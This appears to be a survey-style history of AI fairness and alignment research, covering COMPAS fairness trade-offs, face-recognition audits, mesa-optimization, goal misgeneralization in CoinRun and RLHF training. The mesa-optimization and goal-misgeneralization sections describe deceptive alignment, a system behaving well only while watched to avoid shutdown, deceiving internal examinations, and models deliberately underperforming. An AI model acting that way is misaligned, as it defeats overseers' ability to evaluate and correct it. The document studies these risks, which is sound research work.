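The tool correctly flags a fraction 1−FNR of the people who reoffend, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones, where PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

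A tool can be equally predictive in two groups, and miss reoffenders at the same rate in both, yet wrongly flag people in one group more often. In an invented example, each group has 100 people, and the tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.2 in both. In group A, 50 people reoffend. The tool flags 40 of them, and because four in five flags are correct, it also flags 10 of the 50 people who do not reoffend, or 20%. In group B, only 20 people reoffend. The tool flags 16 of them and 4 of the 80 who do not reoffend, or 5%. People who do not reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

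A better tool would shrink both numbers without changing the ratio. With a PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05, the false positive rates fall to 5% and 1.25%, which is still four to one, because the ratio depends only on the base rates. The designer can remove the imbalance only by giving up something else:

- If a flag must stay 80% reliable in both groups, group A's false positive rate comes down to 5% only if the tool misses 40 of its 50 reoffenders. It would still miss just 4 of 20 in group B.
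- If both groups must have error rates of 20%, the tool has to flag 16 harmless people in group B along with the 16 reoffenders. A flag is then right half the time in group B and 80% of the time in group A.

Chouldechova thought it was preferable, in at least some cases, to let the reliability of a flag differ between racial groups. One way to do this is to set a different cut-off for each group, but then two defendants with the same score can be treated differently because of their race, which many people would also call unfair.

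In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores that state a probability. Their first condition was that a score of 30% should mean a 30% chance of reoffending in each group. The other two were that people who reoffend should have the same average score in each group, and that people who don't reoffend should too. No method can satisfy all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate, and a method can come close only if one of those exceptions nearly holds. The proof makes no assumption about how the scores are produced, so it also applies to scores that human judges assign without a computer.

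More data or a cleverer training method therefore cannot settle the matter, because people disagree about what to optimize for. Somebody has to decide how bad it is to jail a harmless person compared with releasing a dangerous one. Chouldechova cites estimates that releasing a dangerous person is anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad. A defendant might well choose a different number from a prosecutor. The harm of a mistake also depends on how the score is used. Some American courts use risk scores to decide who gets help in staying out of trouble, and a false positive there may benefit the person who receives it.

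The base rates are open to dispute too. COMPAS was tested against arrests, but courts care about crime, and Chouldechova notes that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the FBI's 2015 figures. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing rather than offending.

### Gender Shades and the audit

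In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies faces as male or female. They needed only photographs and access to the products, whereas the COMPAS study needed court records to show whom the errors affected.

Buolamwini and Gebru first had to build a test, because the existing collections of faces were mostly light-skinned (79.6% in one and 86.2% in another) and a product could score well on them but still fail on dark skin. They gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale that doctors use to assess the risk of skin cancer. The results below combine these types into two groups, the three lighter and the three darker.

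| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A company that published only its overall accuracy could have called its product ready for sale. Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the test set but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. Reporting results by sex and by skin colour separately would also have understated the error rate for darker-skinned women. Face++ was most accurate on darker-skinned men, so skin colour alone does not explain its errors.

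The African portraits were on average of lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the pictures were sharp and evenly lit and the members' skin colours varied widely, and they found the same pattern. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. Buolamwini and Gebru did not establish the cause, but they suggest that facial shape, dress or hairstyle might matter along with skin colour.

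This kind of outside test became known as an algorithmic audit. Without needing the company's cooperation, the auditor decides which groups the product might harm, collects cases that represent them, runs the product as a customer would, and publishes the errors for each group, along with the company's name. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested whether naming the companies had helped. All three had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

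That is decent evidence that public embarrassment gets companies to improve their systems, though Amazon and Kairos are a rough comparison, not a control group. The three companies also knew which faces the auditors had used, so the improvement may have been smaller on other faces.

An accuracy audit also doesn't assess what the software is used for. Buolamwini and Gebru pointed out that American police face recognition networks included at least 117 million people, and that African Americans were more likely than others to be subjected to such searches. Reducing errors would spare some people a false accusation, but it would also make the surveillance more effective, so it wouldn't address objections to being watched. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that accountability should also include consent and redress, but their study covered neither.

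### Documentation and participation

An audit finds a problem after a product is on sale. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, including Gebru and Raji, 2018) proposed that developers publish the relevant facts when they release a model. A model card is a one- or two-page document covering who built the model, what it should and should not be used for, how the developers tested it and on what data, and how well it performs for each relevant group and combination of groups.

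The emphasis on combinations of groups comes from law. In 1976 Emma DeGraffenreid and others sued General Motors for discriminating against Black women. The company hired white women as secretaries and Black men in its factories. The judges reasoned that because it hired both women and Black people, it could not be discriminating. If a card reported results for women and for Black people only separately, readers could make the same mistake and overlook poor results for Black women.

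Model cards depend on developers to run the right tests and report bad results. The format also reflects its designers' concerns. *EvalCards* (2025) observes that the original template covers ethical considerations but has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments, which are central to reporting on today's general-purpose models.

In participatory design, the people whom a system will affect help decide what problem it should solve and what counts as a serious error before anyone builds it. The method grew out of Scandinavian trade unions' efforts in the 1970s to influence the computer systems being introduced in their workplaces. For a tool like COMPAS, participants might include former defendants, victims of crime and public defenders. They could say which side of the trade-off in Chouldechova's equation they would rather accept, though they could not remove the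 trade-off itself. If they disagreed, someone would still have to decide whose view prevails.

### Fairness outside the model

By 2019 computer scientists had produced many mathematical definitions of fairness and many methods for satisfying them. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that most of this work was misdirected. They wrote that fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, and that it is a category error to call a piece of software fair by itself when it is only one part of such a system.

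Their simplest argument is that a fairness guarantee can be true of a risk tool but not of the decisions judges make with it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a tool has a false positive rate of exactly 20% for each of two groups, and that judges ignore some of its recommendations. If they release half of the harmless people the tool flags in one group but only a quarter of those it flags in the other, they will wrongly jail 10% of the harmless people in the first group and 15% in the second.

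Selbst and colleagues call this the framing trap, and they describe four more:

- Programmers like code that works anywhere, but a definition of fairness may not travel (the portability trap). A hiring screen that wrongly passes a weak candidate costs the employer an interview, whereas a court tool that wrongly flags a defendant may keep someone locked up.
- No formula captures everything people mean by fairness (the formalism trap). The law may forbid firing a worker for one reason and allow it for another, although the outcome is identical.
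- A new tool changes the institution that adopts it (the ripple effect trap). Judges punish for several reasons, including deterrence and rehabilitation, and a number that measures only dangerousness may crowd out the rest.
- A designer who begins with the technology may never consider doing without it (the solutionism trap).

They recommend that designers include at least one social element, such as the judge's behaviour, in whatever they analyse and make promises about.

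The argument about guarantees is hard to dispute. The practical advice is weaker, since social systems have no obvious boundary and Selbst and colleagues admit that designing for every contingency is impossible. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* reports a common complaint from engineers that calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague to act on when training a model. Removing the software does not remove the problem either. Chouldechova cites a large literature in which statistical tools predict more accurately than professionals, and judges without a tool face the same trade-off that Kleinberg and colleagues proved. Selbst and colleagues do not deny this. They argue that researchers should compare the whole court with the tool against the whole court without it, which very few studies of fairness did.

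### Two conferences

Researchers had been meeting at workshops on fairness in machine learning since 2014, and two full conferences opened in February 2018. Buolamwini and Gebru presented their audit at one of them, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (first called FAT, later FAccT). Two large computing associations, the AAAI and the ACM, jointly ran the other, the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). FAccT drew on computer science, law, the social sciences and the humanities. AIES had a similar mix, with more room for philosophers and economists. Model cards and the paper by Selbst and colleagues appeared at FAccT's second meeting, in Atlanta in January 2019, and Raji and Buolamwini's follow-up appeared at AIES that year.

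Once the field had its own conferences, lawyers and sociologists could present their papers without framing them as machine learning. Technical work still dominated some subjects. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers, drawn from the two conferences, that dealt substantially with whether AI systems are trustworthy. It found that the papers often concentrated on technical precision at the expense of social and ethical questions. The sample is small and covers one topic, but it suggests that the complaint of 2019 still applied to the field's own proceedings.

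A broader count found a similar pattern. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) sorted 692 papers on AI bias, nearly all from 2015 onwards, by subject. The largest group, at 46.1%, covered general methods for defining and reducing bias. Selbst and colleagues had warned about such methods, which are meant to work anywhere. The other groups were language models at 21.8%, health at 16.6%, recommendation systems at 10.0% and data in the form of networks at 5.5%. The first author was based in the United States for 48.7% of all the papers and 58.3% of those on general methods. The searches favoured English-language databases, which exaggerates the imbalance, though Shrestha and colleagues doubt that wider coverage would reverse it.

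The concentration matters if definitions of fairness depend on where people live. Their example is eye contact, which many Westerners take as a sign of confidence and many Japanese people find disrespectful. Software that scores job interviews could pass an American fairness test and still give lower scores to candidates in Tokyo who avoid eye contact out of politeness.

### Whose goal, and who pays for the errors

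Alignment researchers usually ask how to give a system its intended goal, while AI ethics researchers ask whose goal it is and who is harmed by the system's errors. COMPAS shows that a system can have its intended goal without settling either of the ethics questions. Northpointe meant to sell a score that was equally predictive for Black and white defendants, and it more or less did. A critic could accept this and still object to what happened to defendants wrongly rated high risk.

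The two fields overlap more than this contrast suggests. Much fairness research takes a definition of fairness as given and trains a model to satisfy it, which is the kind of task Soares assigned to alignment in 2016. Well before COMPAS made the news, alignment writers had also asked whose goals should count. Yudkowsky's answer in 2004 was everyone's, or at least whatever everyone's improved wishes had in common. Human extinction would harm everyone, which helps to explain why writers on existential risk wrote so little about how harm is distributed.

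Some of the best-known cases of bias are also failures to specify a goal correctly. The most cited paper in Shrestha and colleagues' collection is a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and others of software that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The health systems wanted to find the sickest patients, but the software predicted medical costs. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. An alignment researcher would call cost a badly chosen proxy for illness. Predicting illness more directly would be fairer and would also better match what the health systems wanted. Gender Shades could also be read as a study of robustness, since the products it tested failed on faces that were probably rare in their training data.

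Even if COMPAS had predicted crimes instead of using arrests as a proxy, people would still disagree about whether a court should jail someone for what he will probably do, and about how many harmless people it may jail in the process. In the cleaning-robot examples of 2016, the person giving the instructions was usually also the one who would bear the harm from a mistake, such as a broken vase. Northpointe, however, sold COMPAS to public authorities, and the defendants jailed because of a false positive had never been asked what the software should be designed to achieve.

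## Separating alignment from robustness, 2017 to 2022

Critics of COMPAS could object to the purpose of the software. Machine learning researchers of the same period mostly took a system's purpose as given and studied how reliably the system would serve it. People who worried about advanced AI thought this approach left something out, and they took several years to define what was missing. The papers from that period describe image classifiers and small game-playing programs, which were far weaker than the systems of 2026, but researchers still use the distinctions in them.

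### Robustness as a formula

Training needs a loss, a number that is high when a model's output is bad. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss when a model with internal settings θ receives the input x and the right answer is y. Ordinary training looks for the settings with the lowest average loss on examples from a distribution D:

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ L(θ, x, y) ],

where E means the average.

An attacker can often fool a model trained in this way by altering an input slightly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats resistance to such attacks as a minimization with a maximization inside it, which researchers usually write as

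min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_δ∈S L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here δ is a change to the input, and S is the set of changes open to the attacker, such as altering no pixel by more than a small fixed amount. The inner step finds the most damaging change to each input, and the outer step adjusts the model to reduce its error on the changed inputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier mislabels 5% of ordinary photographs and could be made to mislabel another 40% by a tiny change to each. Its worst-case error rate is then 45%, and training with the second formula is meant to lower that rate. A model that withstands the changes in S may still fail against others. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) notes that adding adversarial examples to the training data gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack.

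Distribution shift needs no attacker. A team trains the model on D, then measures the same loss on a different distribution D′:

E_(x,y)∼D′ [ L(θ, x, y) ].

The usual example is a cow detector that has learned mostly from photographs of cows on grass and fails on a beach. Suppose 95% of the training photographs show grass and 5% show sand, and the detector is right 98% of the time on grass and 40% of the time on sand. Its error rate on the training mix is 4.9%. If half of the photographs it is used on show sand, the same detector has an error rate of 31%.

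Both formulas use the same L as ordinary training. They measure whether the loss stays low when someone tampers with the inputs or when the surroundings change, on the assumption that a low loss is what people want. Alignment researchers doubted this assumption because L might be the wrong measure, or because the trained system might have learned some other goal that happened to keep L low during training.

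### A wrong objective

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) explain the first of these doubts with the example of a self-driving car. Its developers want safe and comfortable driving, which nobody knows how to write as a formula, so they train the car to predict what human drivers do. Many human drivers roll slowly through stop signs. A car that imitates them perfectly will also break the law, even though its loss is as low as possible.

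Minimizing average loss can also favor a model that does worse in rare emergencies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that model A's loss is 0.01 lower than model B's on ordinary roads but 5 higher in emergencies, which make up one moment in 100,000. A's average loss is still about 0.00995 lower, so training selects A even though it may drive into the obstacle. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua stress that such failures can remain even with unlimited data and no optimization errors.

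More data on emergencies would help with the obstacle but not with the stop sign, because the loss rewards rolling through the sign wherever humans do. To fix that, the developers have to change what the loss measures.

### A wrong learned goal

The second doubt applies even if the developers have chosen the right measure. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced terms for it in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A training program is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings for a network and keeps the ones that score well on a measure called the base objective. The network it finds might also be an optimizer. For instance, it might compare plans and choose the one that best serves an objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and its objective the mesa-objective.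 Training only selects a network whose mesa-objective led to good scores on the training data, and no programmer writes that objective.

There are then three goals and two places where they can differ:

intended goal ↔ base objective ↔ mesa-objective.

Outer alignment is the problem of making the training objective match what the programmers intend. Inner alignment is the problem of making the trained network pursue that objective. The car that learns to roll through stop signs is a failure of outer alignment.

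To illustrate inner alignment, Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching the door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so "reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the agent later enters a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may walk skilfully to the nearest red object. The paper calls such an agent "pseudo-aligned". In the most worrying version, called deceptive alignment, the agent understands the base objective and scores well on it only as a means to some other end.

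"Risks from Learned Optimization" defined inner alignment narrowly. The term applied only to systems that search internally for ways to meet an objective, and observing a system's behaviour is not enough to establish that it does this. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle very reliably without searching for ways to do it. The paper also suggested that it might be possible to avoid the problem by preventing mesa-optimizers from arising.

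Later writers used the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" more loosely. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) connect outer alignment with wrong feedback and inner alignment with feedback that is right but compatible with several goals, and they do not require the model to perform any internal search. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) credits Hubinger and colleagues with defining outer alignment as a match between the base objective and "human values", although they had written of the programmers' intended goal. The difference would matter to critics of COMPAS, because a system can do what its programmers intended and still conflict with other people's values.

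### The CoinRun experiment

In 2019 this was an argument about what might happen. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues looked for an example in systems that people could already train. They used a simple video game called CoinRun and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a reward.

OpenAI had built CoinRun to test whether agents could cope with levels they had not seen before, as *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* explains. A program generates as many levels as needed. The player starts at the far left, dodges monsters and other obstacles, and earns its only reward by collecting a single coin at the far right.

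Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, until it reached the coin reliably. They then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random but reachable place. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin but sometimes bumping into it on the way.

How often this happens depends on the scoring. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that only moved and jumped to the right, ignoring the screen, got it in 55.50%. The 3.63-point difference could easily come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level they watched, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it. Their figures differ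 considerably from the original ones because they used a different baseline.

Shah and colleagues also made the coin invisible, and their agents earned almost the same reward as before, so seeing the coin had made little difference to what they did. This result is an average over ten separately trained agents, each tested on 1,000 games, so a single unlucky training run probably doesn't explain it.

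Koch and colleagues also tested what the agent had learned to pursue, and found that neither of its two parts had learned to value the coin. The critic, which estimated future reward, gave its highest values to positions near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The actor, which chose the moves, had simply learned to move right. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent passed through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

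Varying the coin's position during training largely fixed the problem. Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the levels. As the share rose, the agents ran past the coin less often, and even 2% was enough to remove most of the failures. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level.

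The original training could not have determined which goal the agent would learn, because running right and getting the coin earned the same reward in every level. Koch and colleagues accept that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to guess correctly, but they argue that this ambiguity is the problem, since complex tasks are full of goals that coincide in training and diverge later. In another of their tests, an agent learned to find a yellow gem in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always chose the star. Whether that was a mistake depends on if its owner wanted gems or yellow things, and the training did not distinguish between the two.

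### A failure without a loss of competence

The CoinRun result is an ordinary failure under the formula for distribution shift. The training distribution D had coins at the end of the level, D′ had them elsewhere, and the average reward fell. An agent that falls into the first pit would count as the same kind of failure under this formula.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the later version of the study, Langosco, Koch and colleagues distinguish "capability generalization failure" from "goal misgeneralization". In their example of the first, they change the contrast of the picture and the agent can no longer play the game well. In the second, the agent plays as well as before but pursues the wrong goal. Koch and colleagues count a system as having a goal if treating it as pursuing that goal helps predict its behaviour, which does not imply that the system has desires.

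Shah and colleagues added that a failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the system is capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally take this to mean that the system would need only a little extra tuning to perform the task well. Work by Armstrong and colleagues comes close to testing this condition for CoinRun. Their algorithm explored some of the new levels without any reward and produced two guesses at the goal, roughly "get to the right" and "get the coin". A person chose between them, supplying a single bit of information. After another 100,000 training steps, compared with 200 million for the standard agent, their agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. This suggests that the standard agent lacked information about the goal more than it lacked skill. However, the algorithm belongs to the company that published the paper, so outsiders cannot easily check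 the result.

The distinction matters because a skilful agent can do more damage. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in a particular order by following an expert companion. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck and would usually score around 0 or 1. When they replaced the expert with a companion that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent followed it skilfully and built up a large negative score, even though it could observe the penalties as they arrived.

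Goal misgeneralization can also happen without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, an early DeepMind language model, ten worked examples in which a computer asks a user for the values of two unknowns and then does a sum. Given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, the model tended to ask an unnecessary question ("What's 6?") before giving the answer. It could do the arithmetic, but it had learned to ask a question first. These demonstrations show that goal misgeneralization can happen, but not how often to expect it, because Shah and colleagues designed many of them to produce it.

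### Is it ordinary robustness under another name?

A robustness researcher might question whether goal misgeneralization is a new problem, since image classifiers were already known for learning the wrong cue. One system for spotting skin cancer was more likely to call a mark malignant if the photograph included a ruler, and a classifier whose training photographs of wolves all included snow learned to look for snow. Shah and colleagues list both as goal misgeneralization, with "detect rulers" and "detect snow" as the learned goals. If the term covers classifiers like these, it seems to add little to the older term "spurious correlation". More varied training data, the usual remedy for spurious correlations, also fixed the failure in CoinRun.

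The alignment researchers concede much of this. Hubinger and colleagues themselves called pseudo-alignment "a potentially dangerous robustness problem", and Shah and colleagues call goal misgeneralization a strict subset of generalization failures. They defend the category because of what it predicts. An incompetent system can do only so much harm, by accident, whereas a system that competently pursues the wrong goal becomes more dangerous as its abilities grow. Robustness work that improves only a system's skill in new situations could then make matters worse. (In 2026 researchers returned to the contrast and measured how far models' errors are systematic and how far they are merely incoherent.)

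Shah and colleagues also consider Bostrom's warning about a machine that behaves well only while doing so serves its goals. If it predicts that people will shut it down for misbehaving, it will act in training exactly like a system with the intended goal, so no score based on behaviour can distinguish the two. A ruler detector does not raise this problem because it does not model whether it is being tested. Shah and colleagues suggest examining the model's internal workings, but they acknowledge that training against such an examination might produce a model that can deceive the examiners too.

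This is a good reason to study the two kinds of failure separately, but it depends on systems that nobody had in 2022. The objection is right about the coin, and later work on remedies has, if anything, strengthened it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a mouse in a maze where the cheese is nearly always in one corner. If a perfect run is worth 1 point and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the training mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average. Training that can only be relied on to get within 0.02 points of the best possible score may therefore produce that mouse.

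Their remedy has the same shape as the formula for adversarial attacks. Let the regret be the best score possible in a maze minus the score the agent gets. Training then looks for

min over agents of max over mazes of regret.

A second program looks for the mazes in which the agent falls furthest short. If the mouse ignores the cheese, these will be mazes with the cheese far from the corner, so the mouse meets more of them until it learns to look for cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an idealized version of this method rules out goal misgeneralization in any maze the second program can choose. In two of their three games, ordinary training failed until about 10% of levels separated the two goals, and in the third it needed about 1%. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every adversarial method they tried succeeded when 1% of levels separated the goals, and some succeeded with fewer.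 The adversarial methods worked less well when these levels were very rare, and in the most complicated game one of them did worse than ordinary training because its estimates of how far short the agent fell were inaccurate.

The method needs a correct reward in every maze. The second program can expose a mouse that has learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, but it does not help if the reward itself is wrong. For example, a self-driving car judged by how well it imitates people could have zero regret and would still roll through the stop sign, as people do.

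Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua try to bring the wrong objective under the same heading. They propose replacing the single loss with a large family of requirements, each with its own loss ℓ, its own data distribution D and a threshold τ for what is acceptable. The aim is to minimize

P_(ℓ,D,τ)∼T [ E_x∼D ℓ(h, x) > τ ],

which is the probability that the system h violates a requirement drawn at random from the family T. A car would need to pass on stop signs and on emergencies separately, and extra smoothness on an open road would not make up for failing either. Developers would train on some requirements and test on others that the system had not seen. Alignment then becomes a matter of generalizing from known requirements to unknown ones. The proposal makes part of the problem measurable, but somebody still has to decide which requirements belong in T. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua list that choice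 among the questions they leave open, and it is the old question about L in a new place.

### Christiano's definition and the quarrel over it

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", drew the boundary differently. In April 2018 he proposed that an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when A "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He gave the example of a human assistant who is doing their best and buys apples because they think H likes them, when H prefers oranges. By Christiano's definition the assistant is aligned, because the mistake was about a fact and not about whom to serve.

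The definition leaves out a good deal:

- Knowledge and skill. An assistant who learns more about H becomes a better assistant but not a more aligned one.
- Deciding what is right. The system should try to find out what H wants, but it may get this wrong and still be aligned.
- Containment. Locking an AI in a secure computer may prevent harm but does nothing to its motives.
- Some disasters. An aligned AI could, by mistake, build another AI that is not aligned.

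Most robustness work therefore falls outside alignment in this sense. Christiano's definition does not separate outer from inner alignment, though. A system trained on a bad objective and a system that learned the wrong goal from a good objective may both fail to try to do what H, the operator, wants, and both would then be misaligned. The definition is less useful for the CoinRun agent, which had no concept of an operator. Christiano accepted that alignment is difficult to talk about for very simple systems, and that nobody had yet said precisely what it means for a machine to try to do something or for H to want something.

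Rohin Shah, who later led the work on the coloured spheres, liked the definition because it divided the problem into motivation and competence. A well-motivated system might still make mistakes, but Shah thought it much less likely to cause human extinction. The more usual division, between defining good behaviour and getting a system to produce it, leaves urgent problems on both sides.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and longtime participant in these debates, objected on two grounds. First, helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs now counted as competence, and Dai thought readers would conclude that they mattered less. Even a well-meaning AI might give people power faster than their moral judgment could keep up, or produce arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. Second, Dai argued that people at MIRI had already been using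 "AI alignment" for the whole task of making advanced AI turn out well, so anyone who called alignment urgent would now risk being misunderstood.

Christiano replied that the broad definition was useless because it would cover nearly everything, including AI ethics and even work on making AI more capable, if that work led to better outcomes. He said he had taken up the word "alignment" in 2017 at the suggestion of someone at MIRI, and that MIRI's 2014 definition, a system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals", was basically the same as his own. He withdrew his remark that the excluded problems were less urgent, saying that a definition should not settle priorities.

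Each side could cite real precedents. Christiano eventually agreed that at least one very broad use of the term was older than his, but not that the term had clearly had a broad meaning. The 2014 definition also differs from his more than he suggested. An AI that tries to help its operator commit a massacre is aligned with that operator by Christiano's definition, but it is not pursuing a beneficial goal, as the 2014 definition requires. His definition is closer to Soares's from 2016, which left the choice of target to others. Dai had the better case on clarity, since a newcomer could not tell which meaning of "alignment" a writer had in mind. By the end of 2021 Christiano was using a more exact term, describing his subject as "intent alignment" in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021).

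### Alignment as one part of machine learning safety

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) is more about which problems machine learning researchers should work on than about what "alignment" means. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt helped write both this paper and the 2016 list of five problems. The new list has four parts, one of which is alignment. The last column of the table applies Christiano's definition to each part, which the paper itself does not do.

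| Part | Aim | Examples | Intent alignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Withstand attacks, unusual situations and rare extreme events | A car meets a stop sign printed on a shirt | Mostly not: the failures usually concern skill |
| Monitoring | Detect misuse, track predictions and find unexpected functions | A face recognition system opens the door to anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery | Partly: it can reveal bad motives but does not change them |
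| Alignment | Build models that represent and safely optimize human values that are hard to specify | Turning such values into something a model can pursue | Partly: Christiano left out the question of which values are right |
| External safety | Use machine learning to reduce risks in how people handle AI systems | Defending against cyberattacks | No |

Hendrycks and colleagues define "ML safety" as machine learning research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and rare, extreme ones. This is nearly as broad as the definition of alignment that Christiano had rejected, but they use "alignment" for only one part of ML safety. A researcher could therefore work on safety without taking a view on what machines are trying to do.

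They also wanted robustness to cover more than the standard formula. Much of the research allowed the attacker only tiny changes to the input, which made S in the formula too small. A malicious program, for example, can get past a detector without looking almost identical to a harmless one.

Hendrycks and colleagues classify two problems differently from alignment researchers. Their robustness category includes "competent errors", such as an assistant that can book a flight with a credit card but chooses the wrong destination. This is very close to what Shah and colleagues would call goal misgeneralization, which they regarded as part of the study of alignment. Hendrycks and colleagues' monitoring category includes language models that give worse answers than they are able to, because the people supervising a model need honest answers from it to know when to overrule it. Christiano's definition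 suggests that this is a failure of alignment if the model's operator wants the best answer.

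## Language models turn alignment into a training method, 2020 to 2024

GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, had skills that its users often could not get it to use. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) showed that it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a 2026 post, Krueger gives the example of a list that pairs "Strawberry" with "Fraise" and "Orange" with "Orange" and ends with "Apple", which GPT-3 would complete with "Pomme". Direct requests were less reliable. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and it replied with three more requests for stories.

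This reply was a reasonable prediction, because a web page with one writing exercise often has several. Jan Leike, one of the OpenAI researchers, explained such failures the same way in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that the model was predicting how text on a random web page would continue. Ouyang and colleagues, including Leike and Christiano, therefore called the training objective itself "misaligned". GPT-3 also fitted Christiano's division between motivation and competence better than the CoinRun agent had, since it was often capable of a task that it didn't do when asked.

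### How RLHF works

Christiano and others had developed RLHF in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games. To apply it to GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and went through four steps:

1. Demonstrations. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.
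2. Comparisons. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst.
3. Reward model. A second, smaller model learned to predict the rankings by giving each answer a score.
4. Optimization. The first model answered another 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to produce answers with higher scores.

The third step turns rankings into numbers. Suppose that for a prompt x a contractor preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, and let r be the reward model's score. The loss for that pair is

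−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts a difference in scores into a probability that a person prefers the first answer. If the scores are 2 and 1, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the reward model has them the wrong way round, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31, so training pushes the scores apart in the right direction.

A model that simply chased a high score would soon find strange answers that the reward model overrates, because the reward model has learned from a limited set of comparisons. The fourth step therefore maximizes

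r(x, y) − λ log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ],

where π is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability that it gave after the first step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With an invented λ of 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely as before loses 0.3 points of reward. The penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting point but does not correct the reward model's mistakes.

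### What InstructGPT improved

OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt with examples, so skilled prompting could already achieve part of the gain. In tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. The additional training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

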